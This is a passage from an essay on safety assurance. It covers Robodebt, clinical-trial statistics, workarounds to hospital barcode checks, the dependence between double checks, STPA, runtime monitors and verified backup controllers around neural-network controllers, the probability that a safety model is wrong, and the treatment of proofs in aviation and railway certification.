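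The main danger in automating a law is that officials specify the wrong rule. From 2015, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits by taking people's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. The law required the government to use their actual income in each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$39,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives A$1,500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while unemployed. A formal proof that the program computed averages correctly would not have caught this error. The government sent false or inflated debts to hundreds of thousands of people, and conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

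### Clinical trials

A clinical trial is an organisational process with an unusually solid mathematical basis. Researchers don't need a model of the human body to limit the chance that a useless drug passes, because they can derive that limit from a random procedure they carry out themselves.

Suppose researchers randomly choose four of eight patients to receive a drug, which they can do in 70 ways. If the drug does nothing, the same patients will recover whichever four are chosen. Suppose four patients recover, and they are exactly the four who received the drug. Only one of the 70 choices produces this result, so if the drug does nothing, its probability was about 1.4%, however complicated the disease is.

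Researchers often want to look at the results before the trial ends, in case the drug is clearly working. Each look gives a useless drug another chance to pass by luck. With five equally spaced looks and a 5% threshold at each, it passes about 14% of the time. If the researchers use a 1% threshold instead, the total can't exceed 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But 1% is stricter than necessary. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock calculated that a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five looks keeps the total at 5%, which makes it easier for a good drug to pass.

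Designers can also calculate how many patients a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, it needs about 385 patients in each group. With only 200 in each group, that chance falls to about 52%, so the trial will miss a drug this effective nearly half the time. The smaller trial still keeps the same limit on how often a useless drug passes.

A formal proof cannot guarantee that a clinical trial will enrol enough patients. Walters and colleagues (2017) reviewed 151 trials funded by a British public programme and found that only 56% had reached their final recruitment target. Past recruitment at the same clinics helps predict enrolment, but a competing trial or a change in treatment can make those records useless.

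Poor conduct can do worse damage, because it can also invalidate the bound on false success. In 2013, Spanish researchers reported that a Mediterranean diet reduced heart disease in a trial of more than 7,000 people. They retracted the paper in 2018 and published a new version. The trial's design was sound, but it had not been followed completely. At one site, an investigator had assigned whole clinics to the same diet instead of randomising each patient, and elsewhere some people had received the same diet as a relative. The new analysis reached similar results, but the researchers stated their conclusions about cause more cautiously.

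### Barcodes on the doorframe

Hospitals use barcodes to ensure that the right patient gets the right dose of the right medicine at the right time. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used the barcodes at five American hospitals. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and managers, joined hospital meetings and took part in a formal analysis of possible failures. They also examined a month of computer records from four of the hospitals.

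Researchers found 15 types of workaround in hospitals' barcode checks on medicines. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, supply rooms and their own belts. Some scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets, even though the second might have been different. Others left the computer cart in the corridor because it was too big for the room, so they couldn't see its warning that the medicine was for another patient.

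The records covered 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the system for 31,772 of them (10.3%) and overrode the check on the patient's identity in 6,035 of 142,203 cases (4.2%). These figures are a poor measure of how often people defeated the check. Some overrides were reasonable, as when the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets and the system would accept only one of 40 mg. The most dangerous workaround, scanning a barcode on a doorframe, was recorded as a normal scan, so a manager who tested the model against these records would count it as compliance.

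Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes, many of which had little to do with careless nurses. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it. When some batteries failed, staff kept all the devices on charge, which wore the batteries out faster, and one group of hospitals had to replace every battery. In each case, a designer had made a false assumption about the ward.

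The problem persists. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give medicines to 213 patients and saw departures from policy in more than half of the observations. Man, Blandford and colleagues (2025) followed five British hospital wards for the first 16 months after they introduced barcodes and found that scanning rates varied with ward type, time of day and the form of the medicine. A hospital-wide compliance rate could therefore hide a ward where staff rarely scan at night.

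Barcodes can still prevent many medication errors. When Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) compared hospital units with and without them, errors other than wrong timing occurred in 6.8% of doses with barcodes and 11.5% without. A hospital should buy the scanners, but it shouldn't claim that they make it impossible to give a medicine to the wrong patient.

### What a second check is worth

Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm the drug and dose for high-risk medicines. If each nurse misses 1% of mistakes and they work independently, the probability that both miss a given mistake is 0.01 · 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

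They rarely work independently. They read the same smudged label, have the same training, and may trust each other. Koppel and colleagues found second nurses who confirmed medicines without looking at them. Human reliability analysts allow for this with formulas from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the American nuclear regulator. If p is the second person's ordinary failure rate, then under "moderate dependence" the probability that the second person fails after the first has failed is

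(1 + 6p)/7.

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.15. Both nurses then miss a mistake with probability 0.01 · 0.15, or about 15 in 10,000.

| Dependence | Chance that the second nurse fails if the first has | Mistakes that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | p = 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 = 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 = 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 = 50.5% | about 50 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

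The moderate formula is equivalent to assuming that the second nurse simply repeats the first nurse's mistake in one case out of seven and checks independently in the other six. Training the second nurse to be more careful achieves very little, because even if p fell to zero, both would still miss 14 mistakes in 10,000. It is more useful to make the second check different from the first, for example by having the second nurse work out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer.

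The figure of 15 in 10,000 is an estimate, because the levels of dependence come largely from expert judgement. The table suggests that when a safety claim multiplies the failure rates of two human checks, the true chance of both failing could be up to a hundred times as high as the result.

### Modelling without proof

Nancy Leveson, the critic of formal verification, has her own method for analysing organisations as well as machines. *Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or a management team, gives instructions and receives feedback. The analysis has four steps, which a hospital might apply to its barcodes like this:

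1. Define the losses and hazards. Here, the loss is harm to a patient, and the hazard is that somebody receives another patient's medicine.
2. Draw the control structure. The nurse gives the medicine, the scanner sends warnings to the nurse, the pharmacy supplies the doses, and managers set staffing levels and buy the equipment.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each action, the analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard if somebody omitted it, performed it in the wrong situation, performed it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. One answer is that a nurse gives a dose when the scanner has found a mismatch.
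4. Explain how each could happen. The nurse may not see the warning because the cart is in the corridor, and it is there because the managers who bought it never measured the doors.

The last step leads to a remedy, such as putting the warning on the handheld scanner. It also traces part of the cause to a purchasing decision, which an analysis of nurses' mistakes might miss. The problem can occur even when the scanner, the cart and its warning all work as their makers intended.

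Studies that compare STPA with older methods are mostly small, and their results are mixed. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply three methods to a train door, a braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than the other two, but took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with *failure mode and effects analysis*, which lists how each part can fail and what would follow, on a car's collision-avoidance system, and concluded that the two gave similar results. STPA probably finds some control and communication problems that a list of part failures would miss, but there isn't enough evidence to claim that it finds nearly all of them.

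STPA also gives no probability of an accident. Leveson sees this as a strength because she thinks nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a design flaw or a poor management decision. Historical records may show how often a valve sticks, but not how often managers will buy a cart that is too wide for the door. A regulator who has to decide whether a risk is below one in a million will find the lack of a probability frustrating.

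The method also has no equivalent of a verifier. No procedure confirms that the analysts' list is complete, and another team may add to it. A verifier can still use the results. For example, engineers can check the program against the specification "The software never records a dose as given while a mismatch warning is active."

### Organisations that change under the model

Some safety researchers doubt that any fixed model can describe an organisation for long. The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort continually pushes people towards the edge of safe practice. Each small shortcut works, so it becomes normal and the next one goes further. On this view, an accurate model may become wrong within months, even though nobody has decided to change anything.

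Scott Snook described such a process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopter crews were using an identification code meant for flights outside the area and a different radio frequency from the fighters. Snook called the cause *practical drift*. Each group had gradually adapted the written rules to its own daily work, in ways that made sense locally. In terms of proof by parts, every group still relied on guarantees that the others had stopped providing.

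In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson drew a different lesson from the same accident. A diagram of who controlled whom shows that the fighters and helicopters had no working radio link. It also shows that two air traffic controllers had overlapping responsibility for the helicopters, with no reliable handover between them. People can look for such gaps without predicting how anyone's habits will change.

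Her reply is convincing up to a point. A model can show that a control is missing, which is useful to know however much staff adapt. But it is much easier to identify the fatal gap after an accident than to pick it out beforehand from hundreds of harmless ones, and a control that exists at the time of the analysis may later weaken. The model is therefore much better for listing the necessary controls than for guaranteeing that people will keep using them.

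Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, adds that organisations often work only because people depart from the procedure. The nurse who sends the missing blood specimen without a written instruction prevents the failure that the model checker found. A nurse whose scanner has failed should still give a dying patient the medicine, so designers who removed the override to make their proof succeed would make the hospital more dangerous.

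The hospital can keep the override and ask for a reason each time. In the month that Koppel and colleagues examined, nurses recorded 3,631 overrides because a patient's wristband was missing or unreadable. These were about 60% of all overrides of the identity check, and better wristbands would prevent many of them.

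## Monitoring the assumptions and stating the remaining doubt

When nurses record why they overrode a barcode check, managers learn that an assumption has failed, but only after the patient has had the medicine. A *runtime monitor* is a device or program that checks the model's assumptions while the system is running. If an assumption fails, a *backup controller*, which is simpler and better trusted than the main one, can take over before anyone gets hurt.

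Hatfield-Dodds objects that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee. The braking proof assumes the train slows by at least 0.7 m/s every second, which a monitor can check but the verifier can't. His objection does count against anyone who advertises a guarantee without stating its conditions, because nobody then knows what to monitor.

### A monitor for each assumption

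Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its developers validated for certain weather and sensor quality. Once on the road, it has to keep determining whether those conditions still hold and what follows if they don't. For the train, the list might look like this:

| Assumption in the braking proof | What a monitor could check | What could still go wrong |
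|---|---|---|
| The train is travelling at 40 m/s or less | Speed from the wheels, compared with radar | Sliding wheels make the speed look too low |
| The brakes respond within 2 seconds | Time from the command to the rise in brake pressure | Pressure can rise while worn pads grip badly |
| The train then loses at least 0.7 m/s every second | Speed over several seconds of braking | Nobody can measure this until the train brakes |
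| The rail ahead is clean | Forecasts and reports from earlier trains | The latest report may be hours old |

Monitoring the specification itself would be no use, because an alarm that sounds when two trains collide comes too late to prevent the collision. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can often suspend itself after an error, whereas a physical system can't go back in time and try something else. They therefore derive monitors from the verified model, with a proof that each monitor checks the right condition. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the second of two successive measurements from the first. For example, if a quantity can only grow in the model, a lower second reading means that the real system has deviated from the model.

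They also prove that bad commands are easier to handle than unexpected physics. A monitor can reject a bad command before it reaches the motor, and the backup's command replaces it. But a monitor can detect unexpected physics only by its effects. The recovery theorem for unexpected physics assumes that the backup takes over as soon as the departure from the expected physics begins, which is before anyone can detect it. Engineers have to allow extra distance to cover this delay.

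Suppose radar measures the train's speed to within 0.5 m/s, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 1 m/s. After t seconds of braking, a train that meets the assumption shows a loss of at least 0.7·t − 1. A train on wet leaves that really loses 0.3 m/s every second may show as much as 0.3·t + 1. The monitor can be sure of telling them apart only when

0.3·t + 1 < 0.7·t − 1, so t > 5 seconds.

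Starting at 40 m/s, the sliding train covers almost 200 metres in that time. The readings don't include friction, the quantity that matters most, so the monitor has to infer it from the speed.

### One switching decision

A system can be within its safety limit when it is already too late to prevent a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. The system therefore has to switch to its backup while the backup can still recover it.

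Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a way to do this without verifying either controller. Take a warehouse truck that a neural network drives, with a new decision every half second. The truck is moving at 6 m/s, 14 metres from a wall, and it can brake at 2 m/s², so from a speed v it stops within v²/4 metres. At present that is 9 metres. The truck's memory holds a plan, checked half a second ago, to brake until it stands still. The next decision goes like this:

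1. The neural network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second.
2. A backup planner adds an escape to the proposal, which is to brake fully afterwards until the truck stops.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. The truck would reach 7 m/s after 3.25 metres and need another 12.25 to stop, or 15.5 in all. That is more than 14, so the checker rejects the new plan and keeps the old one.
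4. The checker sends the first command of the old plan, which is to brake, and stores the rest.
5. The truck slows to 5 m/s, and the cycle starts again with new measurements, 11.25 metres from the wall.

If the network now proposes to hold 5 m/s, the truck would travel 2.5 metres in the next half second and need another 6.25 metres to stop. The checker accepts that plan, and the network regains control.

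Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the network and the planner produce, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker accepts only plans that keep it safe for ever. The memory then holds a safe plan at every step, by the same induction as for the water tank. If the check takes too long, the truck follows the stored plan, so a slow computer can delay the truck but does not make it unsafe. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

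A checker that rejects every plan also satisfies the safety theorem, but it would never let a parked truck move. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the network always keeps control. The network's commands must always leave an escape, the planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every safe plan.

Developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that the proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. But safety then depends on the accuracy of the checker's model. If a wet floor limits braking to 1 m/s², the truck needs 18 metres to stop from 6 m/s, and it hits the wall while following a plan the checker approved. A cautious checker would compute the reachable set for the weakest braking the floor might allow.

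The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue is little evidence of how often the system would fail, but the pilot was unconscious, so neither the instructor nor the cockpit's spoken warnings could have helped.

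Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor to check the first would need a third, so the practical answer is to keep the checker simple enough to verify. They also warn that the arrangement costs money and adds parts that can fail or that an attacker can exploit, and they advise against it where a simple controller would be enough. False alarms are another drawback. If a monitor wrongly stops the truck once in 1,000 minutes of driving, or about every 17 hours, the warehouse staff may want to turn it off.

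### Short guarantees, and systems with no way out

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest putting a time limit on the guarantee. The AI system runs for a fixed period, and the proof has to cover only that period. The system then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a verifier has approved it again by the end of the period.

However, a series of acceptable short decisions can end badly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe a car that merges a little too assertively and hits nobody, but sets off a wave of braking behind it. Each short proof therefore has to show that nothing goes wrong before it expires and that the system will still have a safe way out at that moment. The warehouse checker shows the latter by simulating the truck until it stands still.

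A backup state need not be a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft circling in clear air and a spacecraft drifting in an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbour as possible backup states. These remain safe only while the fuel lasts and nobody else enters the airspace, so somebody has to monitor those conditions too.

Some systems, such as insulin pumps, can't undo their actions. A pump's safety check therefore has to come before the injection and cover all the hours in which the insulin works. This requires the long proof that short guarantees were meant to avoid. Designers can sometimes add a way to counteract the action instead. For example, some experimental pumps also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Ma and colleagues recommend gathering more information or waiting before an irreversible action, if waiting is safe. Where none of this is possible, the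 honest course is to leave the decision to a person and claim no guarantee for it.

### What a monitor cannot see

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers can't monitor every property they can verify. For example, the only direct way to check that a truck could stop within 9 metres if it had to is to stop it. A monitor can measure brake pressure and floor moisture, but these are only indirect evidence that the truck could stop in time.

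The paper adds that a monitor can be no more reliable than the data it reads. The Uber car's software kept discarding its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement, so a monitor that read only that record might have missed that she was about to cross. A monitor that read distances straight from the radar would not have depended on the software recognising her.

Monitoring for a danger that the modeller never thought of is harder still. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibrated probabilities can't help, because the model doesn't include the danger. But a monitor that compares predictions with measurements can detect the danger's effect without identifying its cause. If the train loses 0.3 m/s every second instead of the predicted 0.7, the alarm sounds whether the rail has leaves, oil or ice on it. This only partly answers Smith's worry about assumptions that nobody has noticed, because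 the danger has to affect something the monitor measures, early enough for the backup to act.

### Doubt that grows with every step

The earlier bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at any one step, falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps if ε is one in a thousand, but only to 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

Cutting the period into shorter guarantees doesn't change this by itself. A hundred proofs of ten steps each give

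((1 − 0.001)¹⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

the same as one proof of 1,000 steps. The improvement has to come from what happens in between. If a monitor detects 99% of the model's failures in time for the backup to recover, ε falls in effect from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, and the confidence over 1,000 steps rises to about 99%. Somebody then has to justify the 99%, preferably by creating such failures on purpose and counting how many the monitor catches.

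### Doubt about the whole argument

Wet leaves come and go, but a missing line in the model is there from the first day. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

A proof supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it shows that a device fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in an hour of use. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and that the device then fails with probability 1 in 100 in each hour. The total is

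10⁻⁹ · 0.999 + 0.01 · 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the proven figure. A better proof that lowered 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no visible difference. Halving the doubt about the model would halve the total. So would halving the failure rate when the model is wrong, which is what a good monitor and backup are for.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unsound argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the argument gives a probability close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

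A figure of 1 in 1,000 may be fair for a product with years of field records behind its model, but it looks optimistic for a research prototype, since Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and they put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals at 1% to 2%. Serious flaws in papers are probably more common than the retraction estimate suggests, since many never lead to a retraction. Neither figure transfers easily to a proof that a computer has checked. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and a proof checker removes nearly all the doubt about the calculations but none of the doubt about the theory or the model.

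### Testing, and testing combined with proof

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. At a failure rate r, the chance of a clean record over m miles is e^(−r·m), so a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, r·m has to be about 3, so a clean million miles shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 per million miles.

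Even that bound holds only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar. Testing alone also cannot practically support very low failure rates. Aviation rules call a failure "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

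Testing is much more useful when there is also a proof. Suppose the device with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model is wrong runs for 300 hours in realistic conditions without failing. If the model were wrong and the device failed in 1 hour out of 100, it would survive the test only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the time. Passing the test therefore cuts the chance that the model is wrong to about 1 in 20,000, and the total risk from 10⁻⁵ to about 5 · 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without the proof, the same 300 hours would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 100 per hour.

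The true failure rate under a wrong model is unknown. If it is much lower than 1 in 100, the test will probably miss it, but it will also do less harm. Taking both effects into account, the worst case is a rate of about 1 in 300, and even then the risk in the next hour is only about 1.2 · 10⁻⁶. The weak point in this calculation is the initial 1 in 1,000, which comes from judgement.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) worked out a related argument for systems with two safety channels, where an accident happens only if both fail. Engineers test the complex channel and prove the simple one correct. Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake, because a situation that is hard for one channel may also be hard for the other.

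Littlewood and Rushby instead ask how likely it is that the simple channel is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail. If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on how hard the situation is.

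An assessor's *estimates* of the two numbers can still be linked. If both channels rely on the same list of requirements, one missing requirement could make both fail. Suppose the chance of that is 10 in a million. The assessor has to add this separately, which raises the total from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million.

A *safety case* puts these pieces into one structured argument. For the warehouse truck, it would contain the proof about the checker, including the assumption that the brakes can slow the truck by at least 1 m/s². Brake tests on wet and dry floors before use would support that assumption. The monitor's log would show how close the braking in each real stop came to that minimum, and the hours of operation without an incident would bound the risk from anything everyone had overlooked. The case should also state the remaining doubt as a number, with reasons, so that a regulator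 can dispute it.

### How certification treats proofs

Aviation regulators in America and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. Its 2011 formal methods supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must never report that a property holds when it might not, and developers must justify every assumption. They must also still test the program on the real computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs when it developed the A380.

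DO-178C doesn't assign software a failure rate. It requires more rigorous work where a failure would be more serious, but developers can't convert that work into a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. This seems wise, given how much the total estimated failure rate depends on doubt about the model.

Railway standards encourage formal methods more strongly. Many systems now in service were developed under EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software. It has four safety levels above the basic one, and "highly recommends" formal methods and formal proof at the top two. A developer may choose other techniques but has to justify them. EN 50128's successor, EN 50716, was published in 2023.

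Rules of this kind are hard to apply to machine learning. Under conventional standards, developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement and test until they have run all of it. The code of a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and a single input can run nearly every line. The behaviour that matters is determined by millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

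Regulators have begun to fill the gap. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more detailed provisions. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI and safety in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard.

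A more immediate route is to certify the small monitor and simple backup around the neural network. An assessor can examine these by established methods while the developer keeps improving the network. Hobbs and colleagues see them as a near-term path to certification for that reason, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for drones, F3269, built on the same idea.

Research on assuring the learned parts themselves is still at an early stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes using AI to turn requirements and failed proofs into candidate monitors, but cautions that producing a monitor doesn't by itself provide assurance in operation. Zou raises a more ordinary difficulty, that the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may each define the operating limits differently. Suppose a car's developers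 simulated rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and a different team set the monitor to intervene at 20. In rain of 15 millimetres an hour, the car would be driving in conditions nobody had examined, and the monitor would not intervene.
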